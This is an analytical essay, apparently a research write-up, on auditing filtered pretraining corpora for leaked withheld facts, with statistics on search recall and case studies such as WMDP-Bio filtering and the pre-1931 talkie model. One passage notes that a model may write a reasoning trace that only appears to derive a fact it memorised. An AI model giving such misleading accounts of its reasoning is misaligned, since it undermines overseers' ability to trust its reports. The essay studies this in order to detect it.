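The keyword list's 98% catch rate comes from a test on research papers and rewritten versions of them. But the prompts for rewriting papers as articles and lectures required the language model to keep all technical terminology. The test therefore measured whether the filter catches the same material in a different style, but not whether it catches material without the terms it depends on.

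Another version of the test added 1,027 target documents from the web. O'Brien and colleagues had chosen these from documents that the keyword list had already flagged, so the list couldn't miss any of them. The published figures confirm this. The number of missed documents was

9,782 × (1 − 0.9802) ≈ 194

without the web documents and

10,809 × (1 − 0.9821) ≈ 193

with them, which is the same number apart from rounding. A web page that explained the subject in everyday words could not have entered the sample.

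Nobody audited the text that remained after filtering. In an appendix, O'Brien and colleagues explain that they didn't measure the filter's accuracy on the real training data because labelling enough of it would be too hard. They read a sample of documents, but only ones the filter had removed, including an article about a cancelled basketball tournament, a news report on oil prices and a forum question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The sample shows that the filter removed a lot of harmless text, but it doesn't show what the filter missed.

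The argument that the filter caught enough is based on how badly the models scored on WMDP-Bio. This is reasonable if the aim is an ignorant model, but the low scores can't establish that the corpus contains no copies of a particular fact. If one of these models stated a withheld fact, someone would still have to search the corpus to find out why.

### Near chance on one test, above it on another

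O'Brien and colleagues asked the questions in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt lists all four options and the model picks one. In the *cloze* version, the model rates each option separately, and the one it rates most probable counts as its choice, as in the Persian experiment. Random guessing scores 25% either way.

| Model | Multiple choice, all questions | Multiple choice, guessable questions removed | Cloze |
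|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Keyword list only | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Keyword list, with the classifier in midtraining | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

The cloze test had 1,076 questions, so random guessing would score between about 22% and 28% in 95% of cases. Both filtered models scored in that range. Their multiple-choice scores are too high to be luck, even with the guessable questions removed.

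A filtered model can answer some questions correctly without knowing any of the withheld biology, because the options themselves can give away the answer. For example, a question might ask why Einstein refused surgery in 1955 and offer "cost", "fear", "age" and a full sentence about finding it tasteless to prolong life artificially. Many people would pick the full sentence without knowing anything about Einstein, because test writers often take more care over the correct answer. On WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest option scores 46%, which is more than either filtered model scored on the full set.

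O'Brien and colleagues looked for guessable questions by giving three larger models only the answer options. The models picked the right answer 50% to 55% of the time. The team removed the 405 questions that all three models got right, leaving 868.

This removed only some of the guessable questions, because a question stayed in if even one of the three models got it wrong. The best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, had answered about 696 of the 1,273 correctly. After subtracting the 405, its score on the remaining questions is

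(696 − 405) ÷ 868 ≈ 33.5%

without reading a single question. The filtered models scored 34% to 35% with the questions in front of them, so they may have done little more than guess from the options. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Llama is a much larger model with an unfiltered corpus and may have recognised which options were true statements. The other two models come out at about 29% and 27% by the same calculation.

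One of the team's failed experiments also shows that scores can rise without a leak. They trained filtered models on biology papers that a language model had rewritten to be false, hoping to make the models even more ignorant. Scores on the biology tests often went up instead. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions. Some true statements may have survived the rewriting, but they seem unlikely to have taught the models much.

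A low score can also mislead, because a model may have stored facts that it fails to output. Two tests make this unlikely here. When the team trained the models on nearly 100,000 extra multiple-choice documents, the filtered and unfiltered models both improved by about two percentage points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap. Training the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect, although it quickly restored knowledge that the team had suppressed in other models after pretraining.

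The filtered models seem not to have learned most of the subject, but their scores are much weaker evidence about any single fact. Allowing for chance, a cloze score of 24.4% is compatible with a model that has learned up to about 29 of the 1,076 answers and guesses the rest. By the same reasoning, the unfiltered model had learned only about 15% of the answers, so for most of the questions there was no knowledge for filtering to remove.

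### How much missed text matters

Every large filter misses some documents, so developers need to know how much a model can learn from them. Shilov and colleagues tried to keep Spanish out of a model trained on children's stories. Even with 99% of the Spanish removed, the model was clearly better at the language than one trained with a filter that removed all of it.

According to the paper, a fifth of the Spanish stories is 144 million tokens, so the 1% that the filter missed comes to about 7 million. A withheld fact with 40 copies left in the corpus gets perhaps a few thousand tokens of exposure. The experiment therefore shows that a filter that catches 99% of a common kind of text can still miss enough for a model to learn from, but it doesn't show that a handful of documents is enough to teach a fact.

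Shilov and colleagues also tested a training method that tolerates missed documents. They reserved a small part of the network for Spanish, allowed stories labelled as Spanish to change only that part, and deleted it after training. Unlabelled Spanish stories also changed mostly that part, even though the method did not restrict them to it. In one test, a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. The finished model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. With ordinary filtering, the model would have trained on all 144 million.

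The same paper has a more realistic test, in which the errors came from an imperfect classifier. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. One filter dropped only the articles labelled as biology. A stricter one also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which were most likely to contain biology that the first filter missed.

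They measured the damage by estimating how much less compute the unfiltered model would have needed to predict a kind of text as well as the filtered model did. For biology, it would have needed 95% less to match the model trained with the basic filter and 96% less to match the one trained with the strict filter. For neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry, the figures were 7% and 67%. The strict filter therefore did much more damage to those subjects while weakening biology only slightly further. Biology scattered through other articles seems to have contributed little to the model's overall ability to predict biological text. It could still have taught the model particular facts, which this measure could miss because it averages over every word, including ordinary ones.

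### Removing phrases instead of documents

Rathi and Radford's experiments with filtering medical text point the other way, since removing scattered phrases worked far better than dropping whole documents. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and used a similar measure. For the largest model, document filtering had the same effect on predicting medical text as cutting an unfiltered model's compute about 30-fold, while replacing individual medical tokens with a placeholder had the same effect as cutting it more than 7,000-fold.

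The document classifier had scored better on its own test, with 0.94 on a scale that combines misses and false alarms, compared with 0.89 for the token classifier. But a filter can label a page correctly and still let a relevant sentence through, as with the New Jersey travel guide, so its accuracy on documents is a poor guide to how much of a subject remains.

The gap between 30 and 7,000 exaggerates the practical difference between the two filters. It was measured by how well the models predict medical text word by word, and the token filter removes exactly those words. On two medical exams, the models scored near chance with either filter, although token filtering lowered scores further on one.

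Rathi and Radford also made their token filter worse on purpose. They flipped a share r of its labels at random, so that some medical tokens stayed in and some harmless ones went out. If the classifier is right with probability a, the new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

If a classifier is 89% accurate, flipping 5% of the labels raises its error rate from 11% to about 15%. In models of up to 521 million parameters, small increases like this made filtering much less effective, but further increases made less difference once the error rate was already high. A stricter threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, but it also removes more useful text. Even with thresholds that removed up to half of all tokens, large enough models could still learn most other subjects from the rest.

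The filtered models retained some traces of medicine. They used medical words when a question contained them, but almost always wrongly. One answer began by saying that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activations could also tell medical tokens from others nearly as well as in an unfiltered model. These models had apparently learned to recognise the subject without learning its facts, so fluent use of technical vocabulary is weak evidence of a leak.

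Token filtering also complicates a later search of the corpus. In one version, Rathi and Radford left the medical words in the text but didn't train the model to predict them. A string search of a corpus filtered this way would find "Einstein died in Princeton" even if "Princeton" had served only as context for predicting the words after it. The searcher would need to know which tokens the model wasn't trained to predict before attributing a correct answer to that sentence.

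It isn't clear whether larger models make missed text more dangerous. Shilov and colleagues expect them to, citing research on deliberately planted documents in which the number needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models grew. A bigger corpus filtered at the same catch rate contains more missed documents, so the catch rate would have to keep improving to stop that number from growing. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with size, but they measured this relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. Their filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, though more slowly than the unfiltered ones. Both could be right, since a large filtered model may fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still know more withheld facts than a small filtered one.

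### A model that should know nothing after 1930

In all of these experiments, leaks are hard to tell from good guesses because the permitted text contains so much related knowledge. Filtering by date makes them easier to tell apart. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They hope to learn whether a model can anticipate later discoveries, so modern text in the corpus would ruin the experiment.

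Some facts that were meant to be filtered out still got into talkie's training data. When asked who was US president in 1936 and what he had signed, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three laws, including the Agricultural Adjustment Act. According to the announcement, an earlier 7-billion-parameter version also contained information about Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion-parameter model contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

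The name alone would be weak evidence of a leak. Roosevelt was governor of New York and a likely candidate for president by 1930, so a well-informed guess could have produced it. The laws are much harder to explain as guesses, because nobody in 1930 could have known what Congress would call them. Talkie dated the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act to 1935, although Congress passed both in 1933. A model can evidently learn from leaked text that a law exists without learning other facts about it correctly.

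Levine and colleagues suspect that modern text entered the corpus in two main ways. Some documents may be misdated, such as a 1950 book catalogued as 1905. Others may be old works with later additions, such as an editor's introduction or footnotes. They also found that modern transcription programs sometimes insert modern facts that are not on the scanned page.

To catch such text, they filtered the corpus with a classifier that looked for anachronistic n-grams and judged each document as a whole. They don't explain in the announcement how the classifier weighs these n-grams, but any rule that judges whole documents has difficulty with old books that have modern introductions. If a 100,000-word novel has a 500-word introduction from 1950, only about 0.5% of the document is modern. A rule based on the share of anachronisms would keep the book, introduction included. Dropping every document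 with a single anachronism would remove it, but would also remove many old books because of transcription errors or coincidental matches.

The words in a sentence about later events may not look modern either. "President Roosevelt" is common in text from before 1931 because Theodore Roosevelt was president from 1901 to 1909, and people spoke of "a new deal" long before it became the name of a political programme. An n-gram filter would need a longer phrase or a date to detect that a sentence was about Franklin Roosevelt.

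Leaks are still easier to search for in talkie's corpus, which is filtered by date, than in one filtered by subject. To decide whether a sentence conveys withheld biology, a judge needs expertise and a rule for how much inference to allow. For talkie, the judge usually only has to know when something happened. Exceptions include events arranged in advance, such as the 1932 Olympics, which the organisers awarded to Los Angeles in 1923. Talkie could therefore name the host city without a leak, but a correct list of the winners would be proof of one.

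A model filtered by date can also be tested without asking it questions. Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how surprising each was to the model. Events after 1930 were more surprising, but the increase was steepest for the 1950s and 1960s. Leaked text about the 1930s and 1940s could have delayed the steepest increase. Continuity could have done the same, since many of the people and institutions in the news in 1935 were already there in 1930.

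None of this identifies the documents that the Roosevelt answer came from. It may instead have come from the chatbot's later training, whose final stage used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6, a modern model that can certainly name the president in 1936. Levine and colleagues blame the pretraining corpus. Putting the same question to the base model, which talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page lists separately, would help to check this. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* quotes Duvenaud as saying that the models aren't yet smart enough to work out their own cutoff date, so asking the chatbot for it wouldn't help.

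The leaks also affect what talkie's results can show. Given a few examples of Python programs, it solved some simple programming problems, once by changing a plus sign to a minus sign to reverse a cipher. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that it understands inverse functions. The announcement calls models of this kind "contamination-free by construction", but a corpus that contains Roosevelt's laws might also contain some modern code. Python is so unlike anything printed before 1931 that an exact search for its common phrases would probably find any that leaked in.

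## What a search that finds nothing can establish

Suppose a developer has searched a filtered corpus for Einstein's death in Princeton by string, by meaning and in several languages, and has found no copy. The model still answers "Princeton" when asked where Einstein died. The developer could make any of the claims below, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What it needs beyond the claim above it |
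|---|---|
| The index doesn't contain the string "Albert Einstein died in Princeton". | A working exact search |
| The corpus contains no residual copy in any wording or language. | Evidence that the searches would have found one |
| The model never saw the fact. | Evidence that the index covers everything the model learned from |
| The model derived the fact. | Evidence that it didn't just guess, and that its answer depends on other facts it knows |

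An exact search settles the claim about the string. The others are matters of probability.

### How far a negative result lowers the probability

If 50 of 100 filtered corpora contain a residual copy, a search with an 80% chance of detecting a copy will, on average, find one in 40 of the 50 and miss it in the other 10. It will also find nothing in the 50 clean corpora, so 10 of the 60 corpora with negative results contain a copy. A negative result therefore lowers the probability of a copy from 50% to 10 ÷ 60, or about 17%.

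In general, if p is the probability of a copy before the search and d is the chance of detecting one that is present, the probability after a negative result is

p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

which gives:

| Probability before the search | After, if d = 25% | After, if d = 80% | After, if d = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 43% | 17% | 5% |
| 90% | 87% | 64% | 31% |

The probability that a copy survived the filter matters as much as the quality of the search. If a filter catches 98% of copies and misses the rest at random, a fact with five copies in the raw corpus has about a 10% chance of at least one surviving. With 34 copies the chance is about 50%, and with 114 it is 90%. With 2,000 copies, survival is practically certain, so a search that finds nothing has probably missed copies that are still in the corpus.

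The chance of finding at least one copy, d, is the same as search recall only when there is a single copy. If 40 copies remain and the search has a 25% chance of finding each one independently, it will almost certainly find at least one. But the copies that survive a filter often survive for the same reason. If all 40 are in Russian, an English search will probably miss them all, however many there are.

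Repeating the search has the same problem. Two independent searches that each detect a copy 80% of the time would lower the probability from 50% to about 4%. If the second search misses exactly the copies that the first one missed, the probability stays at 17%. Now suppose there is a 15% chance that any surviving copy names neither Einstein nor Princeton. Even a thousand different searches for the two names can't bring the probability below

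0.15 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 13%

Exact searches, soft searches and AND queries all depend on English names, so a developer who has run one of them learns more from a Russian search or an embedding search than from running the other two.

### Planting known copies

The 80% in this example is invented. A developer can measure the real figure by planting copies and counting how many the search finds:

1. Someone who hasn't seen the search queries writes passages that state the fact, such as 20 in each of the six forms that the Einstein sentence can take.
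2. The developer runs the original filter on the passages, discards those it catches and asks for replacements until every form has 20 that get through.
3. The developer inserts the passages into ordinary documents and adds these to a copy of the index, but not to the training data.
4. The search runs as usual, including the judge, and the developer counts the planted passages it finds.

The filter step matters because the search is meant to find copies that the filter missed. Planted passages that kept all their technical terms, like the rewritten papers in O'Brien and colleagues' test, would make a keyword search look excellent. Inserting the passages into longer documents also matters, because an encoder can easily match a sentence on its own but miss the same sentence in a travel guide.

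A small test gives only a rough estimate of recall. If the search finds 80 of 100 planted passages, its true recall could plausibly be between 71% and 87%. If it finds all 20 of the Russian passages, it could still be missing one Russian copy in seven.

The developer should also report recall separately for each form. Suppose a search finds 95% of English passages and 10% of Russian ones. If 90% of the planted passages are in English, its overall recall on them is about 87%, but if half of the real surviving copies are in Russian, its recall on those is about 53%.

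Planting copies of a fact in the corpus can't show whether the search would find wordings that the writer of those copies didn't think of. A language model could write thousands of variations, but it might still never call Einstein "the father of relativity".

Another way to check the judge is to have a different model repeat its work. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, did this for an AI system that forecasts events. Testing the system on past events required hiding web pages with information from after the forecast date. One language model filtered the search results, and another, chosen to make somewhat different mistakes, rechecked them. The second model identified 341 leaks, of which the filter had caught 320, or 94%. This is recall measured against the second model's labels, so it doesn't count leaks that both models missed. The second model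 also made mistakes, such as flagging a page about Ethiopia because the title of a link on it contained a later date.

### Estimating what two searches both missed

*Capture-recapture*, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, can also estimate how many residual copies two searches missed. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and see how many of the next catch have marks. If most do, the first catch must have included most of the fish.

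Suppose a string search finds 20 copies and an embedding search finds 15, including 10 of the same ones. Together they have found 25. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a standard formula for the total:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each source found and m is the number that both found. For the two searches, this gives

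N = 21 × 16 ÷ 11 − 1 ≈ 29.5

so they probably missed four or five copies.

The formula assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a copy found by one search is no more likely than any other copy to be found by the second. Suppose the corpus contains 30 English copies and 10 Russian ones, and both searches work only in English. If the searches are independent on the English copies, the expected overlap is 20 × 15 ÷ 30 = 10, as in the example. The estimate of 29.5 is then close to the number of English copies but leaves out all the Russian ones.

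Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they count cases of a disease from two sets of records. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often also responsible for reporting it elsewhere. A case in one database is therefore more likely to be in the other, which makes the estimated total too low. The review recommends using at least three sources, because it is impossible to tell from two alone whether they depend on each other. In the Einstein example, a search in Russian could be the third source.

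Someone also has to decide when two hits are the same copy. If the string search returns an obituary and the embedding search returns a lightly edited reprint, counting them as different copies lowers m and raises the estimate. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, a study of medical literature searches, used approximate matching to identify articles because exact matching would often have failed on small typographical differences in their titles.

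The developer can't apply capture-recapture directly to a negative result. If both searches find nothing, the formula gives an estimate of 1 × 1 ÷ 1 − 1 = 0 copies, however many there are. The developer can use the method only on similar withheld facts for which the searches did find copies, and must then assume that the searches work equally well for Einstein.

### Sampling the text that no search flagged

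Lawyers often have to find every email relevant to a lawsuit among millions. They use search terms or a classifier, and then may check a random sample of the remaining documents for anything relevant. This check is called an *elusion test*. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines *elusion* as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. In a dispute between the companies O2COOL and Deal Genius, a court ordered Deal Genius in 2023 to run an elusion test on emails that its search queries hadn't matched, according to the decision published by FindLaw.

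An elusion test is attractive for corpus searches because it doesn't depend on guessing how a copy might be worded. The judge reads documents drawn at random, whatever names or language they contain. Its weakness is that copies are so rare. If the true share of documents containing a copy is r, the chance that n random documents include none is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3 ÷ n. So if 300 documents contain no copy, the developer can be 95% confident that

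r < 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

In a corpus of 500 million documents, 1% is 5 million.

Larger samples improve this slowly. *Heuristic Stopping Rules* describes an "odd fixation" in e-discovery on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion to within two percentage points. If none of the 2,399 contained a copy, up to about 625,000 documents in the corpus still could. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 40 do, the judge would have to read about 37.5 million documents, or 7.5% of the corpus. For the same reason, a 1% sample is nearly useless for finding rare copies.

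*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that even in lawsuits, samples of 385 or 2,400 documents give only a coarse estimate of recall, the share of relevant documents that a search finds. Such an estimate "may identify a major failure, but cannot guarantee success", because a random sample may contain very few relevant documents. Lawyers can tolerate missing some relevant emails, but a single missed copy can be enough to explain why a model knows a fact.

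A developer can learn much more from the same effort by sampling where copies are likely. Suppose 200,000 documents mention Princeton but no search has flagged them. If a random sample of 300 contains no copies, at most about 2,000 of the 200,000 documents contain one. A language model could also read all 200,000. Neither method would find copies that use another name for Princeton.

An elusion test can also miss copies that the search found and the judge then rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article by an executive at an e-discovery company, describes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which this happened. A sample of the documents that the software had discarded contained nothing relevant, so the software reported 100% recall. An expert who reviewed a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing the earlier decisions, measured 64% recall.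 Human reviewers had wrongly rejected some relevant documents, and the elusion sample didn't include those. The author has argued against relying on elusion tests alone since 2013, but the explanation doesn't depend on that view.

Choosing the right documents to sample can prevent this. In the O2COOL case, according to the law firm Sidley, the sample had to come from both the documents that matched no search term and those that reviewers had rejected. A developer should likewise include passages that the judge rejected. Overall recall is the search's recall multiplied by the judge's. If the search passes 80% of the copies to the judge and the judge accepts 90% of those, overall recall is 72%.

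### Text that the index leaves out

Even with perfect recall, a search that finds nothing shows only that the indexed text contains no copy. The model may have learned the fact from text outside the index, such as the data from later training stages that the smaller OLMo 2 index leaves out.

Text written by another model is a particular risk because it can reintroduce a filtered fact. A developer might filter every statement of Einstein's death from the pretraining corpus, then train the model on conversations written by a chatbot whose own training data included such statements. One of those conversations could mention in passing that he died in Princeton. A search can cover the conversations too if the developer kept them.

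Some training methods can convey a fact without any document stating it. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model to match another model's probabilities for the next word. If the text reads "Einstein died in his sleep", the other model might give "Princeton" a high probability after "Einstein died in", and the new model would learn to do the same, although the word never appears in the text. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and a grader scores them. A grader with the correct answer could reward the model whenever it happened to guess that Einstein died in Princeton. To exclude these routes, the developer has to know which facts the other model and the grader could supply.

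People outside the developer usually can't search the pretraining corpus. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) compares the documentation of 41 language models or groups of models against 24 criteria for disclosing how they were pretrained. None met the criteria for external access to the data or for reporting overlap between training data and tests. These criteria are strict, since even Olmo 3 didn't meet them. But for 27 of the 41, developers had published the weights without the resources needed to reproduce the training data, so a searcher would have no corpus to index.

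Developers don't necessarily disclose more about later versions of a model. Across 24 comparisons between a model and its successor, the disclosure score fell in 11 and rose in six. The report on the first Llama model listed its data sources and their proportions, while later Llama reports gave only broader categories. Documentation of one version may therefore not show what the next one was trained on.

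A published cutoff date also doesn't establish that a model never saw a fact. Murphy chose models whose stated cutoffs came before the events they had to forecast, but notes that this doesn't prove that their later training data contained nothing newer.

*Membership inference* tries to avoid the missing corpus by testing the model itself. It looks for signs that a model trained on a particular text, such as unusually confident predictions of its exact wording. It can't replace a search for withheld facts, for several reasons:

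- The tester needs a candidate text. If nobody has thought of the memoir that calls Einstein "the father of relativity", nobody can test for it.
- Most such tests look for familiar wording, while the model may have learned the fact from a paraphrase or translation. The methods that Yao and colleagues tried missed nearly every model trained on translated questions.
- A model can find "Einstein died in Princeton" unsurprising because it inferred the fact, without having seen the sentence.
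- A negative test has its own chance of missing a text that was there.

Suppose a membership test correctly flags 20% of the texts that a model trained on and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the test doesn't flag a text, the odds that the model trained on it fall to 0.80 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.84 times their earlier value. A probability of 17% would fall only to about 15%.

### A 13-gram check as proof of absence

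*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a recent audit, moves from the claim about strings to a claim about what a model could have learned. It examines whether models do better on a test when their training text uses similar words. A model trained on the fifth of a corpus whose word frequencies best matched seven tests scored 4.13 percentage points higher on those tests than one trained on a random fifth.

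The advantage may have arisen because the selected documents contained the test questions. To check this, Kim and colleagues searched all 630 million documents of DCLM, a corpus of web text, and removed the 0.13% that shared 13 consecutive words with any item from 12 tests. They then repeated the selection and trained new models. The advantage fell to 3.40 points, a change they attribute to ordinary variation between runs.

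This is good evidence that verbatim copies of the questions don't explain most of the advantage. But Kim and colleagues go further, claiming that a model whose training pool has no overlap with the tests "cannot have memorized the items it is scored on". They consider contamination "ruled out at both ends", meaning in both the training text and the test questions.

A 13-gram search can't support that conclusion, because it misses most reworded questions, as Spiesberger and colleagues' comparison of decontamination methods showed. Reworded questions are a particular concern here because the selection method favours documents that use the same words as the tests, so it may well favour paraphrases of the questions.

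After removing the matching documents, Kim and colleagues scanned samples of a million documents from the new training sets and found no matches. The scan used the same 13-gram rule as the removal, so it confirms that the deletion worked but could not have detected any remaining paraphrases.

The audit also searched for test questions in samples of up to a million documents from each of four corpora. In DCLM, it found matches for 0.08% of ARC-Challenge questions and 0.64% of MMLU questions. Xu and colleagues searched the whole of DCLM-baseline and labelled 32.6% of ARC-Challenge questions and 27.7% of MMLU questions as dirty. They used a different matching rule, but sampling probably explains much of the gap, since a million documents is less than 0.2% of the corpus's 630 million.

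Kim and colleagues are more careful elsewhere in the paper. They say the audit doesn't rule out that contamination affected SciQ and MMLU results in their comparison between corpora. They also report results for an in-house 30-billion-parameter model and acknowledge that they didn't audit its second-stage training data beyond the usual production checks.

### Using a control model to measure guessing

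A model may guess a fact it never saw. Testing a *control model*, a comparison model known not to have had access to the fact, shows how often guessing or general knowledge is enough to answer correctly.

Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested whether language models judge news claims by reasoning about them or by remembering how the story turned out. They asked Qwen3-14B whether each of 2,554 claims was true, without giving it any evidence, then asked again with the names replaced by placeholders. A model that relied on memory should do worse without the names.

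Hiding names makes a claim harder to judge even for a model with no memory of the story. To measure this effect separately, Lu and Setiawan gave the same claims to GPT-2-XL, whose training text dates from December 2017 or earlier and so predates 97.5% of the claims. They also repeated the test on phi-4, another recent model.

| Model | True claims recognised, names shown | True claims recognised, names hidden |
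|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 42.1% | 13.1% |
| phi-4 | 27.7% | 3.9% |
| GPT-2-XL (control) | 39.4% | 68.6% |

Qwen's overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8% because it also rejected more of the false claims, so accuracy alone would have hidden most of the change.

Lu and Setiawan checked whether each model was drifting towards one answer. With the names hidden, Qwen's estimated probability that a claim was true fell by an average of 0.28 for true claims and 0.09 for false ones. The estimates from GPT-2-XL, the control, rose by almost the same amount for both, 0.09 and 0.10, so its shift had little to do with whether the claims were true. Lu and Setiawan conclude that most of Qwen's drop came from losing access to remembered outcomes.

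The conclusion is plausible, but GPT-2-XL is a weak control. With the names shown, it was right 60.6% of the time, while answering "false" to everything would have scored 67.9%. Lu and Setiawan note that a control proves nothing if it shows no drop only because it performs badly. A more capable model might do worse with the names hidden even if it had never been trained on the outcomes, because it could use the names to draw on earlier facts, such as what a politician had promised before 2018.

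The masking also turned some claims into nonsense. In a claim that Russia had developed a vaccine against COVID-19, the program mistook the disease for a person, so the masked version described a vaccine to fight somebody. A model could sensibly reject that claim without having forgotten anything.

For a withheld fact, the best control would be a model with the same size and training method as the filtered model, trained on a corpus that contained the related facts but certainly not the fact itself. Being certain of that requires the same search that the control is meant to supplement. Collection dates can help with recent events, since a corpus collected in 2017 cannot contain a 2020 news story. This is a stronger guarantee than talkie's, which relied on publication dates that could be wrong. But collection dates don't help with older facts, such as those about Einstein, who died in 1955.

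A control is more informative across many facts than for one. Suppose a filtered model gets 45 of 100 withheld facts right and a good control gets 40. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the filtered model's score gives little reason to suspect a leak. If the control gets only 15 right, guessing doesn't explain the difference, but leaked copies or better reasoning could.

The control's score also affects how to interpret a negative search. Suppose the search leaves a 17% probability (odds of 1 to 5) that the corpus contains a copy, and the model then answers "Princeton". If the model would give that answer 90% of the time with a copy and 30% of the time without one, the answer triples the odds to 3 to 5, a probability of about 38%. The starting probability must not already take the answer into account, or the same evidence is counted twice.

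If a fact is hard to guess, a correct answer can far outweigh a search that found nothing. Talkie named the Agricultural Adjustment Act, which didn't exist in 1930. If a model without a leak would produce such a name once in a thousand attempts, the same calculation raises the probability of a leak from 17% to over 99%. In that case, the search probably missed something, either in the corpus or in the later training data.

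### Did the model derive the answer?

A developer who claims that a model derived a fact needs evidence of how the model reached it. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. A model might write that Einstein worked at the Institute for Advanced Study, that the Institute is in Princeton, and that he therefore probably died in Princeton. The withheld fact appears only at the end of the trace, so the model seems to have worked it out.

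A model that had memorised the fact could still write a reasoning trace that appears to infer it. It may already be likely to answer "Princeton" and produce a plausible argument for that answer, or the memorised fact may influence which line of argument it follows. Murphy searched the forecasting system's reasoning traces for events that should have been unavailable to it, and warns that finding none doesn't rule out that the model learned the outcome in training. A trace is more informative when it does contain a withheld detail. If the model mentions the date of Einstein's death and the name of the hospital, and the developer withheld those too, a leak becomes much more likely.

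A better test is to change the facts that the argument depends on. The developer could retrain the model without the documents that place the Institute in Princeton. If the model still answers "Princeton" with the same confidence, the answer didn't require the written argument. If the answer changes or becomes less confident, it depended on those documents, provided that none of them also stated where Einstein died. The test can still fail when the evidence is spread across so many documents that deleting a few changes nothing.

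A less expensive version needs no retraining. The developer can ask the model where Einstein would probably have died if the Institute had been in Chicago. An answer of "Chicago" would show that the model can make the inference, but not that it arrived at "Princeton" that way.
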